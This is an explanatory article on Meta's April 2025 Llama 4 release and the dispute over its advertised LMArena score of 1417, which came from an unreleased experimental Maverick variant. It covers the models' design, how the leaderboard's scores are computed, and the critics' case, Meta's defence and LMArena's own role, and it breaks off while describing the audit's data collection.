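# Meta's Llama 4 launch and the dispute over its leaderboard score

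## What Meta released and how the leaderboard ranked it

Llama 4 is a family of large language models, the kind of program behind AI chatbots. Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, announced it on Saturday 5 April 2025. Meta had published Llama models since February 2023, and from the second generation onwards almost anyone could download them. The announcement, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), introduced two models available for download, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, and previewed a third, Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training. It also advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena, a public website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. That score put Maverick second on the site, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

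The 1417 score came from what Meta called an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, which LMArena listed as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. Meta did not release that version. The Maverick that people could download was Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct. Within days, the difference between the two versions led to a public dispute over Meta's honesty and LMArena's rules.

### The models

The usual measure of a language model's size is its count of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 4 was Meta's first generation of models to use a mixture-of-experts design, which splits some of a model's layers into parallel blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The computer must hold all the parameters in memory but uses only a fraction of them for each token, so each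 Llama 4 model has two sizes, its total parameters and the active parameters used per token.

In Maverick, ordinary layers alternate with expert layers. Each expert layer sends a token to one expert that all tokens share and to one of 128 others, so each token uses 17 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters, or about 4%. Scout also uses 17 billion parameters per token but has far fewer experts. The figures below come from Meta's announcement and from *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), which takes its title from the announcement but is an independent compilation of the public documentation.

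| | Scout | Maverick | Behemoth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 17 billion | 17 billion | 288 billion |
| Total parameters | 109 billion | 400 billion | nearly 2 trillion |
| Experts | 16 | 128 | 16 |
| Longest input, in tokens | 10 million | 1 million | not given |
| Training data, in tokens | about 40 trillion | about 22 trillion | not given separately |
| Training time on Nvidia H100 chips | 5.0 million hours | 2.38 million hours | not given |
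| Status on 5 April 2025 | released | released | in training |

Scout and Maverick accept text and images and produce text and code. Scout's selling points were that it can take in very long documents and that it fits on a single H100 chip if its parameters are stored at reduced precision. Maverick needs a whole server of H100s. Meta called it the "product workhorse" for assistants and chat.

Meta used Behemoth, which it never released, to train the smaller Maverick through codistillation. In this method, the smaller model learns from both the actual next token in its training text and the probabilities that the larger model assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information than the right answer alone. Meta credited codistillation with substantial gains in quality.

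The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one index. The released version of Maverick ranked 15th of 101 models on that index at launch, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page. By mid-2026 it ranked 160th of 248.

Both released models have open weights, meaning that Meta published their weights, or trained parameters, so that others could run the models on their own machines. Meta's licence is more restrictive than an open-source one. It requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to reach a separate agreement with Meta, and it has withheld rights to the Llama 4 models from people and firms based in the European Union, except as users of finished products. *The Llama 4 Herd* notes that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, argues that Llama licences do not meet it.

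Open weights matter to the dispute because the published file stays fixed. Anyone with enough hardware can run the released Maverick and compare its output with what a leaderboard shows under the same name. When a company offers a model only through its own servers, it can change the model without telling anyone, and outsiders have to rely on the company to tell them which version they are using.

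### Post-training, variants and test sets

A model fresh from its main training run, the base model, continues text. It does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training is the further training that makes it one, and Meta published both products of the process for Scout and Maverick, a base version and an "instruct" version. Meta reported three stages for Maverick, in this order:

1. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers.
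2. Online reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, receives a reward for good ones, and shifts towards whatever earned the reward.
3. Direct preference optimization, in which the model trains on pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better, and becomes more likely to produce the better kind.

Meta limited the amount of training in the first and last stages. Its engineers had found that too much of either could over-constrain the model, which limited its exploration during reinforcement learning and reduced its accuracy in reasoning, coding and mathematics. They therefore used older Llama models to grade the fine-tuning examples by difficulty and removed more than half of them as too easy, or 95% for Behemoth. During reinforcement learning, they alternated between training the model and using it to filter the prompts, keeping those of medium or high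 difficulty. The last stage addressed remaining problems with response quality. Meta said the hardest part was balancing image and text input, reasoning and conversational ability.

A developer can strike that balance in more than one way. Post-training the same base model with different data or settings produces variants that may share almost all their knowledge but differ considerably in the length, tone and formatting of their answers. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a company near the end of development typically has a handful of candidates of roughly equal overall quality, each better at different tasks, and choosing the official one is a compromise. The experimental Maverick was a variant in this sense. Meta's announcement gives the recipe above for Maverick in general, with no separate one for the experimental chat version.

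Developers compare models mostly with benchmarks, and most benchmarks are test sets, which are fixed collections of questions with known answers that the model must not have seen in training. Meta reported that the released Maverick scored 69.8% on one of these, a set of difficult science questions called GPQA Diamond. Test sets cost little to run and give repeatable results, but they are vulnerable to contamination. Once the questions are public, they can end up in training data, accidentally or not, and a model trained on the answers will score higher than its ability warrants. LMArena's founders gave this as one reason for building an alternative. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) also objected that fixed questions with one right answer miss the open-ended way people use chatbots.

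### From votes to a score

LMArena began in April 2023 as a university project called Chatbot Arena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Chatbot Arena* with nine models and 4,700 votes from the first week. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people. Two years after its launch, AI companies, including Meta, were quoting its scores in their announcements.

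A visitor types any request they like. Two models, picked by the site and identified only as A and B, answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation or vote at once for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad". The names appear only after the vote. Votes count towards the ranking only if they were cast while the names were hidden. To protect anonymity, the operators also filter out conversations that mention a model or company name. Voters follow no marking scheme and give no reasons. Chiang and colleagues chose this design because it is hard to get thousands of strangers to apply the same scale, whereas anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. They checked a sample of the votes against expert raters and found good agreement. Still, a vote records only a preference, and a person may prefer an answer because it is correct or because it is friendly.

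The simplest way to rank the models would be by the share of votes each one wins. But a model that has mostly faced weak opponents would then look better than it is. LMArena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every competitor a strength and takes the chance of a win to depend only on the difference between two strengths. On LMArena's scale, if model A's score is *d* points higher than model B's, the predicted probability that A wins a vote is

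P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If a hypothetical model A has a score of 1300 and model B has 1200, the gap is 100 points. The formula gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 0.64, so A should win about 64 of every 100 votes. With equal scores, each model should win 50%. A gap of 10 points gives the higher-scoring model 51%, a gap of 200 gives it 76%, and a gap of 400 gives it 91%, or ten wins for each loss.

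In practice, the site calculates the scores from the votes. It finds the set of scores that makes the votes cast as probable as possible, a method called maximum likelihood. If A and B were the only models and A had won 64 of their 100 battles, the best fit would put A about 100 points ahead. If a third model, C, had faced only B and lost 64% of those battles, the fit would put C about 100 points below B and 200 below A. It would then predict that A would beat C about 76% of the time, although the two had never met. The site can therefore rank models that have not all played each other. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

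The numbers 10 and 400 are a convention. Chiang and colleagues write the same formula with *e*, as 1/(1 + e^(ξ′ − ξ)), where ξ and ξ′ are the strengths of the two models. These strengths are small numbers, and multiplying them by 400/ln 10 and adding a constant turns them into familiar-looking ratings. *DSArena* (2026), a paper about a similar leaderboard for data-science agents, shows that this conversion gives the formula above, because the added constant cancels when one score is subtracted from another and e^(ln 10 · u) equals 10^u. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) reproduces code from LMArena that sets the scale to 400, the base to 10 and the starting rating to 1000.

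The scale comes from the Elo system used in chess. LMArena used Elo at first, and people still call its scores Elo, as Meta did in its announcement. Elo updates a player's rating after each game and so gives recent games more weight, which suits people because their skill changes. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the group that then ran the site, explained that it switched to Bradley–Terry because most models do not change, so all votes can count equally regardless of order. The method therefore assumes that each name on the leaderboard refers to one unchanging model, and for that reason LMSYS began listing different versions of the same commercial model separately. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 released three months apart differed by 49 points.

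Because the added constant is arbitrary, a score such as 1417 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores from the same calculation. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, a post that accompanied the public release of its ranking code, includes an example fitted to a batch of votes the site published in July 2025. In that example, the experimental Maverick rates only 1067, but the top model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rates just 1124. The 57-point gap means that Gemini would win about 58% of votes between the two.

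Every score has a margin of error, which shrinks as votes accumulate. Chiang and colleagues define a model's rank as one plus the number of models that are clearly better. A model is clearly better than another if the bottom of its score range is above the top of the other's. In the example just mentioned, the experimental Maverick is ninth by score, but only three of the eight models above it are clearly better, so this rule would rank it fourth. When many models have similar scores, a modest difference in score can move a model many places.

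Style control and pre-release testing, two other features of the site, come up repeatedly in the dispute. Style control is a statistical adjustment for the length and formatting of answers. Voters tend to favour longer and more heavily formatted answers, so LMArena can add length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry equation as separate terms, leaving a score that reflects what they don't explain. According to Arena's *FAQ*, companies enter unreleased models under codenames, often several variants at once, and Arena adds a model's score to the public leaderboard under its official name if the company decides to release the model and it meets the site's policy.

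### Chronology

- 5 April 2025: Meta released Scout and Maverick, previewed Behemoth and advertised the score of 1417.
- 5–7 April: Testers discovered that the Maverick competing on LMArena was not the one Meta had released, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* recounts.
- 7 April: LMArena said that Meta should have made the customization clearer, and promised to add the released Maverick and update its policies; the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the statement on his blog the next day.
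- The same week: A Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated Llama 4 to raise its benchmark scores, a denial noted on Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick* page.
- 11 April: The released Maverick stood 32nd on LMArena, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*; an update of 12 April to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) gave the same rank.
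- Late April: Singh and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, published their audit of LMArena and reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before the launch.
- January 2026: The Financial Times published an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", as quoted in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

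## The case that Meta misled the public

The main complaint against Meta is about presentation: critics objected that it used the experimental Maverick's LMArena score of 1417 to advertise a different model, the one people could download. LMArena voters did give the experimental model that score, and Meta did label the model as experimental.

### What Meta disclosed

Meta opened its announcement with five bullet points. The third, about Maverick, ends with the sentence at the centre of the dispute, in which Meta claimed that the model "offers a best-in-class performance to cost ratio with an experimental chat version ...". In the fifth, Meta invited readers to download Scout and Maverick that day.

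Meta did not mention LMArena or the experimental version again in the text of its launch post, which it labeled a 12-minute read. It described Maverick's post-training at length and called the result an "industry-leading, general-purpose chat model", but never explained how the experimental chat version differed from that model. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, used almost the same sentence about the score in his own launch post, which Willison reproduced.

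Meta gave a more specific notice in small print under a chart on the Llama website, where it described the version tested on LMArena as "optimized for conversationality". TechCrunch first reported this, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). The model's name on the leaderboard also ended in "Experimental".

From all this, a careful reader could learn that the version was experimental and that Meta had tuned it for conversation, but not that it was missing from the downloads or that the downloadable Maverick might score much lower. heise online made the same distinction, writing that Meta had named the model correctly but had not indicated that the result did not apply to the freely available one.

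The Verge wrote that Meta had made its admission in "fine print", and other outlets repeated the phrase. That is a fair description of the note under the chart but not of the announcement, where the words "experimental chat version" are in ordinary type right beside the number.

### What a reader would infer

A performance-to-cost ratio is useful to a buyer only if both figures describe the same product. The Decoder reported on 7 April that hosting companies were charging a median of $0.24 per million input tokens and $0.77 per million output tokens for the released Maverick, the only version a buyer could get. That was up to ten times less than OpenAI's GPT-4o. But the score Meta cited, which was higher than GPT-4o's, came from the experimental version, which nobody sold. A developer who combined the two figures would conclude that Maverick offered better conversation than GPT-4o for perhaps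 a tenth of the price, which Meta had not shown for any model the developer could buy.

The label did less to prevent the mistake than it might seem. With Llama 2, released in 2023, "chat version" had meant the assistant model as opposed to the base model, so someone who knew the series could easily take the phrase to mean the instruct model on the download page. The word "experimental" wasn't much of a warning either. According to FastML's *llama 4 smells bad*, about half the models on the leaderboard had a label such as "experimental" or "preview", and people tended to ignore these labels as long as a model performed well.

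LMArena's published rules encouraged the same inference. In a policy dated 31 May 2024, LMSYS (2024) reserved the public leaderboard for models that outsiders could download, access through a programming interface or use as a service. If a company tested an unreleased model under a codename, LMSYS would report the result only to that company and then remove the model. The rules may have changed by April 2025, but anyone who remembered them had reason to think they could use a model listed in second place under its own name.

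The best evidence that the presentation misled people is a correction in Willison (2025), *Initial impressions of Llama 4*. Willison wrote on launch day that Maverick was now second on the leaderboard. He later added that the model in second place was not the one Meta had released, and that he had missed the phrase about the experimental version. He quoted Meta's announcement elsewhere in the same post, so he had not been relying on headlines. One example cannot show how common the mistake was, and nobody seems to have measured that. But if Willison, who follows such releases closely, could miss the phrase with the text in front of him, less attentive readers probably did too.

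### How testers found the mismatch

Testers seem to have noticed the model's behaviour before Meta's wording. Maverick gave them very different answers on LMArena than on other services. The difference remained even with Meta's recommended system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts, so a missing prompt could not explain it.

On 7 April, Al-Dahle blamed reports of mixed quality on faulty installation, which was plausible at the time. When Willison tried Scout through one service on launch day, the model filled 20,000 tokens with repetitive junk, and he suspected a broken copy. But Maverick performed differently on LMArena than elsewhere because the two Mavericks were different models. That explanation was in Meta's own announcement, and testers found it within about a day.

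With its 7 April statement, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the disputed model's battles, including the users' prompts, the answers and the votes, so people could judge for themselves.

In a statement that Willison (2025) preserved, LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of the site's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

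This is milder than much of the coverage. LMArena did not accuse Meta of breaking a rule, and the word "clearer" implies that Meta had disclosed something. The Verge and heise online both noted that the site did not expressly forbid customized versions. But LMArena went further than Meta in describing what the model was tuned for. Meta's phrase, "optimized for conversationality," sounds like a product feature. If LMArena was right that the model was optimized for human preference, Meta had tuned it for the quality the site measures.

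Three weeks later, *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025) called the affair a "leaderboard scandal" and LMArena's statement a "pseudo-apology" for letting it happen. Beyond a clearer label, Willison now wanted a footnote to each top score stating how many variants the company had tested and how the others had scored.

### The argument

The critics made their case in blog posts and interviews, often in a few irritated sentences. Spelled out, it runs like this:

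1. A benchmark score helps people choose a model only if it belongs to the model they will get.
2. The score of 1417 belonged to the experimental Maverick, and people who downloaded Maverick got a different model.
3. Meta withheld the experimental Maverick, so nobody could choose to use the model that had earned the score.
4. Meta nevertheless printed the score in support of a claim about Maverick's value for money. Readers therefore came to believe something false about the download, even though the sentence was literally true.

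Willison put the first three steps most bluntly. He told The Verge that the second place had "really impressed" him and that he regretted not reading the small print. He called the score "completely worthless to me" because "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on." A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's Substack likewise asked what the point was of advertising a score from a model "different to what's actually available to the user".

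The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert was angriest about the third step. In Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), he called Meta's presentation "sneaky" and its LMArena results "fake", and described the decision not to release the model behind its main marketing push as "a major slight to Meta's community". The complaint has particular force because Meta had built its reputation on giving its models away, and developers had come to Llama because they could run it themselves.

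Calling the score "fake" goes too far, since the votes were genuine and only their connection to the download was misleading. Lambert also found the experimental Maverick "juvenile" and thought it was ruining the technical reputation of the release, while he found the version on other services "quite smart", with a reasonable tone. By his account, developers may have received the better model for their purposes. The advertisement was still misleading, because the score gave them no reliable information about what they had downloaded, but a lower Arena score does not by itself measure how much they lost.

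Gizmodo's *Meta Cheated on AI Benchmarks* compared Meta to laptop makers. Its writer, who once ran a benchmarking lab, recalled companies that sent reviewers laptops without the preinstalled junk software that slowed down the ones in shops. A reviewer's measurements of such a laptop would be accurate but would mislead a customer who bought the ordinary one. The parallel is close, except that Meta labeled its special version.

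Mowshowitz (2025), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, drew the broadest conclusion. In *llama does not look good 4 anything*, he moved Meta from the group of labs that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek to the group "whose pronouncements about model capabilities are not to be trusted". The leaderboard was only part of his reason. He also thought that Meta had chosen benchmarks and competitors that made its models look good, and that the released models did badly on most independent tests. Because his verdict covers the whole launch, someone could accept every criticism of the 1417 score and still think the verdict too harsh.

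### Misleading presentation and cheating

Gizmodo and heise online used the word "cheat" in their headlines, which blurred two accusations that need different evidence. The first is that Meta advertised the score of a model it was not releasing. Meta's announcement and LMArena's listing establish the facts behind that charge, and the dispute is over how to judge them. The second is that Meta trained Llama 4 on the questions in its test sets, which would be a much more serious breach. Al-Dahle denied this outright.

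Mowshowitz had no doubt that the version on LMArena differed from the released one, and he thought Meta had tuned it for the site's rankings or something similar. He used the phrase "actual outright cheating" only for anything beyond that, and opened a prediction market on whether it had happened, though he expected that nobody would ever know for sure. He thought the accusation that Meta had deliberately trained on test questions was probably false, but he suspected that the company had not tried hard enough to keep them out of its training data.

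The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Deep Learning, Deep Scandal*, focused on the more serious charge and did not discuss the experimental Maverick. His source was an anonymous rumour on Reddit, originally in Chinese, that Meta's leaders had blended test data into the training to get better results. Marcus found the rumour plausible but wrote that he could not vouch for it. He cited two things that seemed to support it, the general disappointment with Llama 4 and the recent departure of Meta's head of AI research. Both are equally consistent with an honestly trained model that was not very good, and Lambert thought the departure was probably unrelated to Llama 4.

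Neither charge depends on the other. LMArena has no fixed list of questions with right answers, so the switch of models there is not evidence that Meta trained on the answers to science or coding tests. Even if every other benchmark result was clean, the 1417 score still belonged to a model that nobody could download. The charges are connected through trust in Meta. Mowshowitz wrote that he would once have doubted that Meta would let contamination happen, and that he now had less doubt. It is reasonable to become more suspicious for this reason, but the suspicion is not evidence about the training data.

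### What the case needs, and where it is weakest

The charge that Meta misled the public depends on the two versions of Maverick having substantially different scores. If the released version had also scored about 1417, Meta would have been guilty of little more than sloppy labelling. But when LMArena tested the released version, it ranked far lower, in 32nd place, which establishes this part of the case.

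The case also requires that a reasonable reader would have taken the score as evidence about the downloadable model, and Meta's defense is stronger here. From the first day, Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version" in the same sentence that reported it, and testers used that wording to uncover the mismatch within about a day. A company determined to hide the switch could have left the phrase out, which would have made it much harder for outsiders to prove that there were two models.

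Critics can fairly reply that readers could understand the label only if they already suspected that Meta had two Mavericks. The people who worked it out were specialists with the time to compare answers across several services, and a business choosing a model from a chart would not make that comparison. Meta could have removed the ambiguity by adding the words "not available for download", or by printing the released model's score next to the other one.

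Intent is much harder to establish, though most of the critics' argument does not depend on whether Meta wanted readers to miss the label. About three weeks later, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in an interview quoted by Willison (2025) that his team had found it "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that would rank near the top, and that the released version had no such tuning. Meta clearly understood the difference between the two by then, but the remark does not show whether the people who wrote the announcement expected readers to overlook it.

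## Meta's defence

Meta answered its critics mainly through Ashley Gabriel, a spokesperson who emailed a short statement to The Verge within two days of the launch, and Mark Zuckerberg, who gave a longer and rather different account three weeks later. Al-Dahle's post of 7 April, which VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs* printed in full, dealt with test sets and uneven quality but did not mention the leaderboard.

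### What Gabriel and Zuckerberg said

Gabriel wrote that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and described the experimental Maverick as "a chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LMArena". The word "also" suggests that Meta built the version for chat and that the high score was a by-product. Gabriel added that Meta had now released its open version and looked forward to seeing how developers would customize it. heise online found the reply somewhat evasive, and it does not address the critics' main question of why Meta had advertised the score of a model it was keeping back.

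The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published his interview with Zuckerberg, *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*, on 29 April 2025, the day of Meta's first conference for Llama developers. Patel pointed out that the released Maverick was only 35th on LMArena and asked about the impression that open models were falling behind. Zuckerberg replied that tests like LMArena often focus on uses that have little to do with what ordinary people do in a product, and that many are "quite easily gameable". For example, he said, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 was a great model but was not near the top, while his own team had found it "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could be. He said the released version, "the pure model", had no such tuning.

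He also gave a commercial reason for paying less attention to such rankings. He said optimizing too much for them had "led us astray" because it had not produced the best product, the most use or the best feedback in Meta AI, the assistant built into the company's apps.

These remarks and the facts of the launch make a respectable defence. By Zuckerberg's count, almost a billion people a month were using Meta AI, so Meta had good reason to tune models for conversation and to try many versions. When one version did well on LMArena, Meta reported its score, said in the same sentence that it came from an experimental chat version, and broke no express rule of the site. It then gave away a model without the leaderboard tuning that anyone could test. On this view, people who thought the downloadable model had scored 1417 had misread a labelled claim and cared too much about one website's ranking.

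Gabriel's remark about customization suggests a further argument, though neither Gabriel nor Zuckerberg made it. Developers value an open model partly because they can adapt it, and Meta published a base version of Maverick for that purpose. A chat version that scored 1417 would show what the base was capable of. It would presumably also cost the same per token to run, since further training does not change a model's size. This is probably the most charitable reading of Meta's claim about performance and cost.

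But Meta gave developers no separate recipe for the experimental version, and what was easy for Meta's team, with Meta's data, may not have been easy for anyone else. The cost comparison also has a problem, because The Decoder noted that the experimental Maverick consistently wrote longer answers in the battles LMArena published, so each answer would have cost more even at the same price per token. And if Meta meant the score to show what developers might achieve, it could have written that.

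### The label and the rules

Meta did label the score, but not clearly enough to support its defence. Sherwood News' *Meta scrambling to defend its AI after Llama 4 benchmark bungle* quotes the full note under the chart: "LMArena testing was conducted using Llama 4 Maverick optimized for conversationality." A reader could easily take this as a description of the released Maverick model, especially since, according to VentureBeat, the chart appeared on the site where people downloaded it.

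The labelling may not have been consistent either. *Notes on Llama 4*, a post on the blog of the software company Composio, reproduces launch text that attributes the 1417 score to "a chat version", without the word "experimental". This second-hand copy is weak evidence, but if it is accurate, some readers never saw the word on which Meta's defence most depends.

LMArena had no express ban on customized models, and its later policy gives Meta some indirect support. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now requires a company that wants a score listed before its model is generally available to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. The 2024 policy had no such requirement, so Meta can reasonably say it did not violate one.

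LMArena had no rule about which models a company could enter, but that gap could not make Meta's decision to advertise one model with another's result fair. LMArena's policy governs dealings between the site and the companies that submit models, including whether the site may list or remove a model. The people reading Meta's announcement had no part in that arrangement, and what Meta owed them depends on what it led them to believe.

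### The argument from ordinary experimentation

Gabriel was right that companies experiment with variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit by Singh and colleagues, objects to the practice but supports Meta's claim that it was not alone. It describes a small group of companies that tested many versions privately on LMArena and released only the best performer. LMArena defended the practice in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, which said that any company could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that helping companies find their best models "is a good thing". It added that LMArena had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025 for Cohere, the company where most of its critics worked.

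So the private testing alone is little reason to single out Meta. But LMArena's argument holds only if the company releases the version that tested best. If a company tries ten versions and publishes the one people like best, its users benefit from the test. Meta advertised the score of one version and published another, so people who downloaded Maverick did not get that benefit. Even in the practice that Singh and colleagues criticize, the company releases the high-scoring model. Meta would need examples of other companies advertising one version's score while releasing another, and neither Gabriel nor Zuckerberg gave any.

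The other half of the argument is that tuning a model to please people is ordinary product work. This is generally true, since a chatbot that people dislike talking to is a bad one. Meta also wrote openly in its announcement about balancing intelligence with conversational ability.

Zuckerberg's account makes it harder to describe the experimental Maverick this way. He offered the tuned version as an example of how easily a company can game a benchmark. The example works only if his team had aimed at the ranking, or at something that raises a ranking without making the model more useful. If the tuned version had simply been better to talk to, its high rank would have counted in LMArena's favour. Zuckerberg did not name the experimental Maverick, and he said only that the tuned version "could be" near the top. But he very likely meant the model with the 1417 score, since he was answering a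 question about Maverick's place on LMArena.

Gabriel described a chat model that happened to score well, while Zuckerberg's example implies that Meta tuned a model to score well. Both accounts could be true if Meta made a more conversational version in good faith, saw it rise on LMArena, and then found it less useful in its own products. That would fit Zuckerberg's remark about being led astray, but he was talking about Meta's experience in general and did not say that this had happened with Maverick.

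### Open weights as a check

Zuckerberg told Patel that one advantage of open source is a community that can "poke holes in your stuff". Early outside testing supports his claim. By 7 April the testing company Artificial Analysis had run both released models through seven standard tests. It gave Maverick 49 points, more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but fewer than DeepSeek's latest V3 model, which scored 53, The Decoder reported. The testing did not require Meta's permission, and within two days of the launch a buyer who ignored the leaderboard could get a fairly good idea of how the released Maverick performed.

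The early checks were not entirely reliable. Artificial Analysis soon changed its scoring to accept multiple-choice answers in another format, which raised Scout's total from 36 to 43 but Maverick's by only one point. Meta itself asked for patience because Al-Dahle expected hosting services to need several days to get the models working properly. It would be inconsistent to argue both that anyone could check the models at once and that the first results should not count.

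Open weights were least useful for checking the disputed Arena score. A developer with the right hardware can run a science test on the model independently, but an Arena score requires thousands of votes from LMArena's visitors. Outsiders had to wait for the site to add the released Maverick, whose rank was public by 11 April, six days after the launch. They could not run the experimental version at all and had only what LMArena showed them about it.

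Meta's release of the weights is evidence against a long-term plan to deceive. A company that wanted the confusion to last would have been unwise to give the public a fixed copy of the lower-scoring model on the day it advertised the higher score. The release is weaker evidence about whether Meta was content to have a flattering number in the launch-day headlines.

### Advertising the score and dismissing it

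Zuckerberg had a fair point about LMArena's limits. When the released Maverick appeared in 32nd place, The Decoder cautioned that Alibaba's older Qwen 2.5 models ranked above the widely used Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7, and that the differences in score were often marginal. This gave developers who relied on Claude no reason to switch to Qwen, and the released Maverick's low rank did not prove that it was a bad model.

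By the same reasoning, the experimental version's second place did not prove that Maverick was a good model. Yet Meta's announcement on 5 April offered that version's Arena score as a reason to choose Maverick, and it was the only test result given as a number in the announcement's five main points. Zuckerberg gave reasons to disregard such scores on 29 April, when the released model was in 35th place.

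He might have changed his mind in between, but he told Patel that Meta had been trying for about a year to judge its models by their usefulness in Meta AI, and that it had learned about the trouble with optimizing for benchmarks along the way. He did not say exactly when. If Meta learned this before the launch, the people who approved the announcement were relying on a measure that their own company had reason to distrust.

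An obvious commercial explanation is that a company can think poorly of a ranking and still advertise a good result because customers pay attention to it. Willison told The Verge that LMArena was the most widely respected general benchmark "because all of the other ones suck". The explanation makes Meta's behaviour understandable, but it doesn't help customers who assumed Meta thought the score was meaningful.

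When Patel asked which benchmark he wanted Llama 4 to win, Zuckerberg said Meta's was "basically user value in Meta AI". Patel objected that nobody could use this to compare Meta's models with others. Zuckerberg thought Meta might be able to make that comparison by running other companies' models in its product, but he gave no results. He also said that Meta looked at users' "revealed preferences", meaning what people choose rather than what they say they want. LMArena's votes are also choices, so his complaint must be that LMArena has the wrong voters or that they ask the wrong things. That is a reasonable complaint, but much less damning than the charge that the site is easy to game.

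The more natural reading of Zuckerberg's description of the released Maverick as "pure" is that the model had no tuning for LMArena in particular. That is compatible with Meta's announcement, which praised the result of post-training that had aimed partly at conversation. If he meant that the model had no tuning for conversation, he contradicted the announcement.

Meta still has little support for calling the released model an "industry-leading" chat model, because LMArena voters did not rank it that way and Meta published no comparison from its own apps. Zuckerberg was "pretty happy" with the first Llama 4 releases in April 2025, but Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told the journalist Alex Heath in January 2026 that Llama 4 "wasn't amazing at anything", according to Finviz's *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth calls Llama 4 a disappointment* (2026). Kantrowitz (2026), in *Meta's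 Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*, quotes him calling it "a pretty public disappointment" in July 2026. Bosworth was speaking with hindsight and was by then promoting Meta's newer models, so his remarks do not show what the company believed at the launch.

Meta's model card, which gives the models' specifications and test scores, is less open to criticism. It lists results under the names of the released models, so a developer who chose Maverick from the model card alone would not have relied on the experimental version's score. *The Llama 4 Herd*, the independent compilation of public documentation, classes the 1417 score as a marketing claim and advises readers to keep it separate from the model card's results. In August 2026, Meta's Llama 4 page still listed Maverick's results on image, coding, reasoning and language tests, along with an estimated running cost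 of 19 cents per million tokens, but no Arena score.

Unlike Gabriel's statement, Zuckerberg's account gives a plausible reason for withholding the experimental Maverick. If tuning for LMArena makes a model worse for real users, Meta was right to release the other version, and the critics who wanted the high-scoring one were asking for an inferior product. This part of the defence is convincing, but it also means that Meta advertised Maverick with the score of a version it thought was worse for users.

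## The case that the leaderboard's rules were at fault

Meta could advertise the score of 1417 only because LMArena had calculated it and put it on the public leaderboard. Some critics therefore blame the site as much as Meta. LMArena let a company enter many unnamed versions of a model, see the results privately and choose which one to make public. A high rank is worth a lot of money, so a company that declined to do this risked falling behind rivals that did. Willison thought the site was "very actively incentivizing models to game the system". On this view, Meta took advantage of lax rules, and the remedy is to improve them.

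The same evidence can also support blaming the companies. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter (2025) cited it as an example of how large developers raise their scores, alongside a complaint that OpenAI had adjusted a coding benchmark in its own favour.

### The rule LMArena did not apply

LMArena published the experimental Maverick's result even though it already had a rule that should have kept the model off the leaderboard. In its 2024 policy, LMSYS had reserved public listing for models that outsiders could use. LMArena stood by this principle after the dispute, writing in its reply to the audit by Singh and colleagues that its policy had always been "to only publish the results for publicly available models".

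LMArena's 2024 policy had no step for comparing the tested model with the released one, and the site listed a model with "Experimental" in its name. LMArena may still have assumed that Meta would release the model it had submitted, which would fit the site's complaint of 7 April that Meta had interpreted the policy in an unexpected way.

This lapse does not contradict Meta's position that it broke no express rule, but it does mean that LMArena was partly at fault as well as wronged. LMArena could have asked Meta where the public could get the model before ranking it second.

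### What the audit counted

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper by Singh and colleagues, provides the fullest evidence about the site's practices. It covers about two million battles, 243 public models and 42 providers (the companies and laboratories that supply models). Most of the data came from LMArena, which had removed the private tests before publishing it. To find those tests, the researchers wrote a program that visited the site from January to March 2025 and collected 5,864 battles, about 150 a day.

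The program asked the two anonymous models "Who are you?" and sometimes also asked which company had trained them. It then asked an easy question, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. LMArena filters out conversations that reveal a model's identity, so these votes should not have affected the rankings. The researchers attributed an unlisted model to Meta when it repeatedly answered that it was Llama, trained by Meta.

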